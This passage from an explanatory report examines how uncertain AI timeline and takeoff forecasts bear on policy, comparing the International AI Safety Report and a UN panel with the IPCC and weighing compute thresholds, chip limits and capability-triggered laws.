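Neither edition gave its own date for human-level AI. The January 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed even about the coming months, and that progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. It also projected that, if trends continued, developers would train some models in 2030 with about 10,000 times as much computation as the largest model of 2023. The February 2026 edition described it as plausible that by 2030 progress would level off, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI sped up AI research.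 It presented the takeoff models' central idea as a possibility but did not endorse any model's estimate of when a takeoff would happen or how fast it would be.

It also extended the trend in METR's time horizon and concluded that AI might complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. That date already looks late, because the 80 per cent horizon that METR reported in May 2026 is only three doublings short of three working days, or 24 hours. Even at seven months per doubling, AI would reach 24 hours in early 2028.

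The first edition also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. Its authors stopped writing on 5 December 2024, two weeks before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note saying that o3's results might mean faster progress than the report described. The team has since published shorter updates between editions.

The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, so it can discuss timeline and takeoff models but doesn't have to adopt one.

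| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Hundreds of authors, nominated by governments and observer organisations | About 100 experts under one chair | 40 members, serving as individuals |
| Role of governments | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Final say over the text | Governments and authors together for the summary | Chair and writers | Panel |
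| Usual interval | Five to eight years | About one year | One year |

The AI experts have the final say, so governments cannot weaken their findings. However, no government has committed itself to those findings, and the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

The larger difference is in the models and evidence available to the experts. IPCC authors can compare dozens of models and check them against outside evidence. Even with the same rules, including line-by-line approval, an AI panel would have a handful of related models and few tests that could distinguish between them.

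### How much a policy asks of a forecast

Adequacy depends on the purpose, so a forecast too weak for one policy may be good enough for another.

| Policy | What it needs from a forecast |
|---|---|
| Safety rules due by a fixed year | A date, with a reliable estimate of how early the milestone might come |
| Liability, incident reporting, independent checks | A serious possibility of harm |
| Government testing of systems above a set amount of computation | A link between computation and danger |
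| Ban on AI that can automate AI research | Good reason to think that such AI leads to superintelligence |
| Limit on the chips companies use for AI research | Evidence that fewer chips would slow the research |

Few current proposals depend on an exact date. Burnham's four principles (human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use) would make sense whether AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2040. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for American regulation in August, a month after *AI 2040*. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the method behind *AI 2040* as "scenario scrutiny", which means finding a policy's weak points by writing out in detail how it might work, and this doesn't require predicting anything.

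Policies triggered by a measurement avoid dates but still rely on a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would set up a federal testing programme. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill-summary site CongressDocket. At the rate of improvement that Patel and Han measured, a developer in 2028 could stay just under that limit with a system as capable as one trained with about 6.6 times the limit in 2025. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so it might expire when it was most needed.

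Kokotajlo's main request to the Senate shows that a policy can be less sensitive to a disputed number than a forecast is. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half their computing power for AI research and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10 per cent. The effect depends on how well labour can replace chips, which is uncertain. With the earlier formula for research output and unchanged labour, a fivefold cut in chips would reduce research output to 52 per cent of its present level if the two are strong substitutes, and to 20 per cent if they can't replace each other at all. Research would slow a lot in both cases, and the real effect could be larger because AI systems that do research also run on chips. A legislator could accept this argument without a view on the date of superintelligence, but would still need to defend the policy's drawbacks.

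### Planning for any date

Since forecasters disagree by decades, governments could choose policies that work whichever forecast is right. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, takes this approach in its 23 recommendations on automated AI research, which include preparing with China to verify future agreements. IFP intends the recommendations to cost little or bring other benefits even if the automation never happens. Jackson (2026), at the research organisation RAND, similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* for making resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy.

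People with very different forecasts can agree on such measures. Marcus thought in 2025 that human-level AI within three years was very unlikely, but he could not rule it out within ten and wanted preparations to start at once. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country, but supports a new AI agency and thinks a pause of some years may be needed.

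The policies that make sense whenever takeoff happens are mostly mild. If AI takes over AI research next year, officials would learn more from incident reports about a process they had no power to slow. A pause would give them that power, but it would be expensive if the acceleration then faded anyway. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst raised the usual objection that China would not pause too. Governments still need at least a rough probability of an early takeoff to choose between mild and drastic measures, but the models are worst at estimating that probability.

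Governments could wait for a better estimate. The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. AI companies would also keep building in the meantime, so governments that waited would in effect be choosing to let the companies set the pace.

Governments faced the same choice over climate change. In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC expected that scientists would need at least another decade to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally. Governments still signed the UN climate convention in 1992. They could rely on well-tested physics, which AI forecasters lack, and the convention set no binding limits on emissions. So governments were willing to act on a serious possibility, but only by making modest commitments.

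The best compromise seems to be to pass a law now that takes effect when AI reaches a measured level of ability, provided that level leaves enough time to respond. Suppose regulators need 18 months to prepare and want to be ready when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. The law must then take effect at 28 hours if this time horizon doubles every seven months, or at about 7 hours if it doubles every four. The right trigger still depends on the growth rate, but the law would no longer depend on a ten-year forecast.

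London's planners have an easier version of this problem because the sea rises slowly and tide gauges can track it to the centimetre. At the recent global rate, it would rise only about 14 centimetres in the 30 years between the decision on the Thames Barrier and the deadline for the new defence. By contrast, METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so regulators who chose the 28-hour trigger could not have been sure when AI had reached it.
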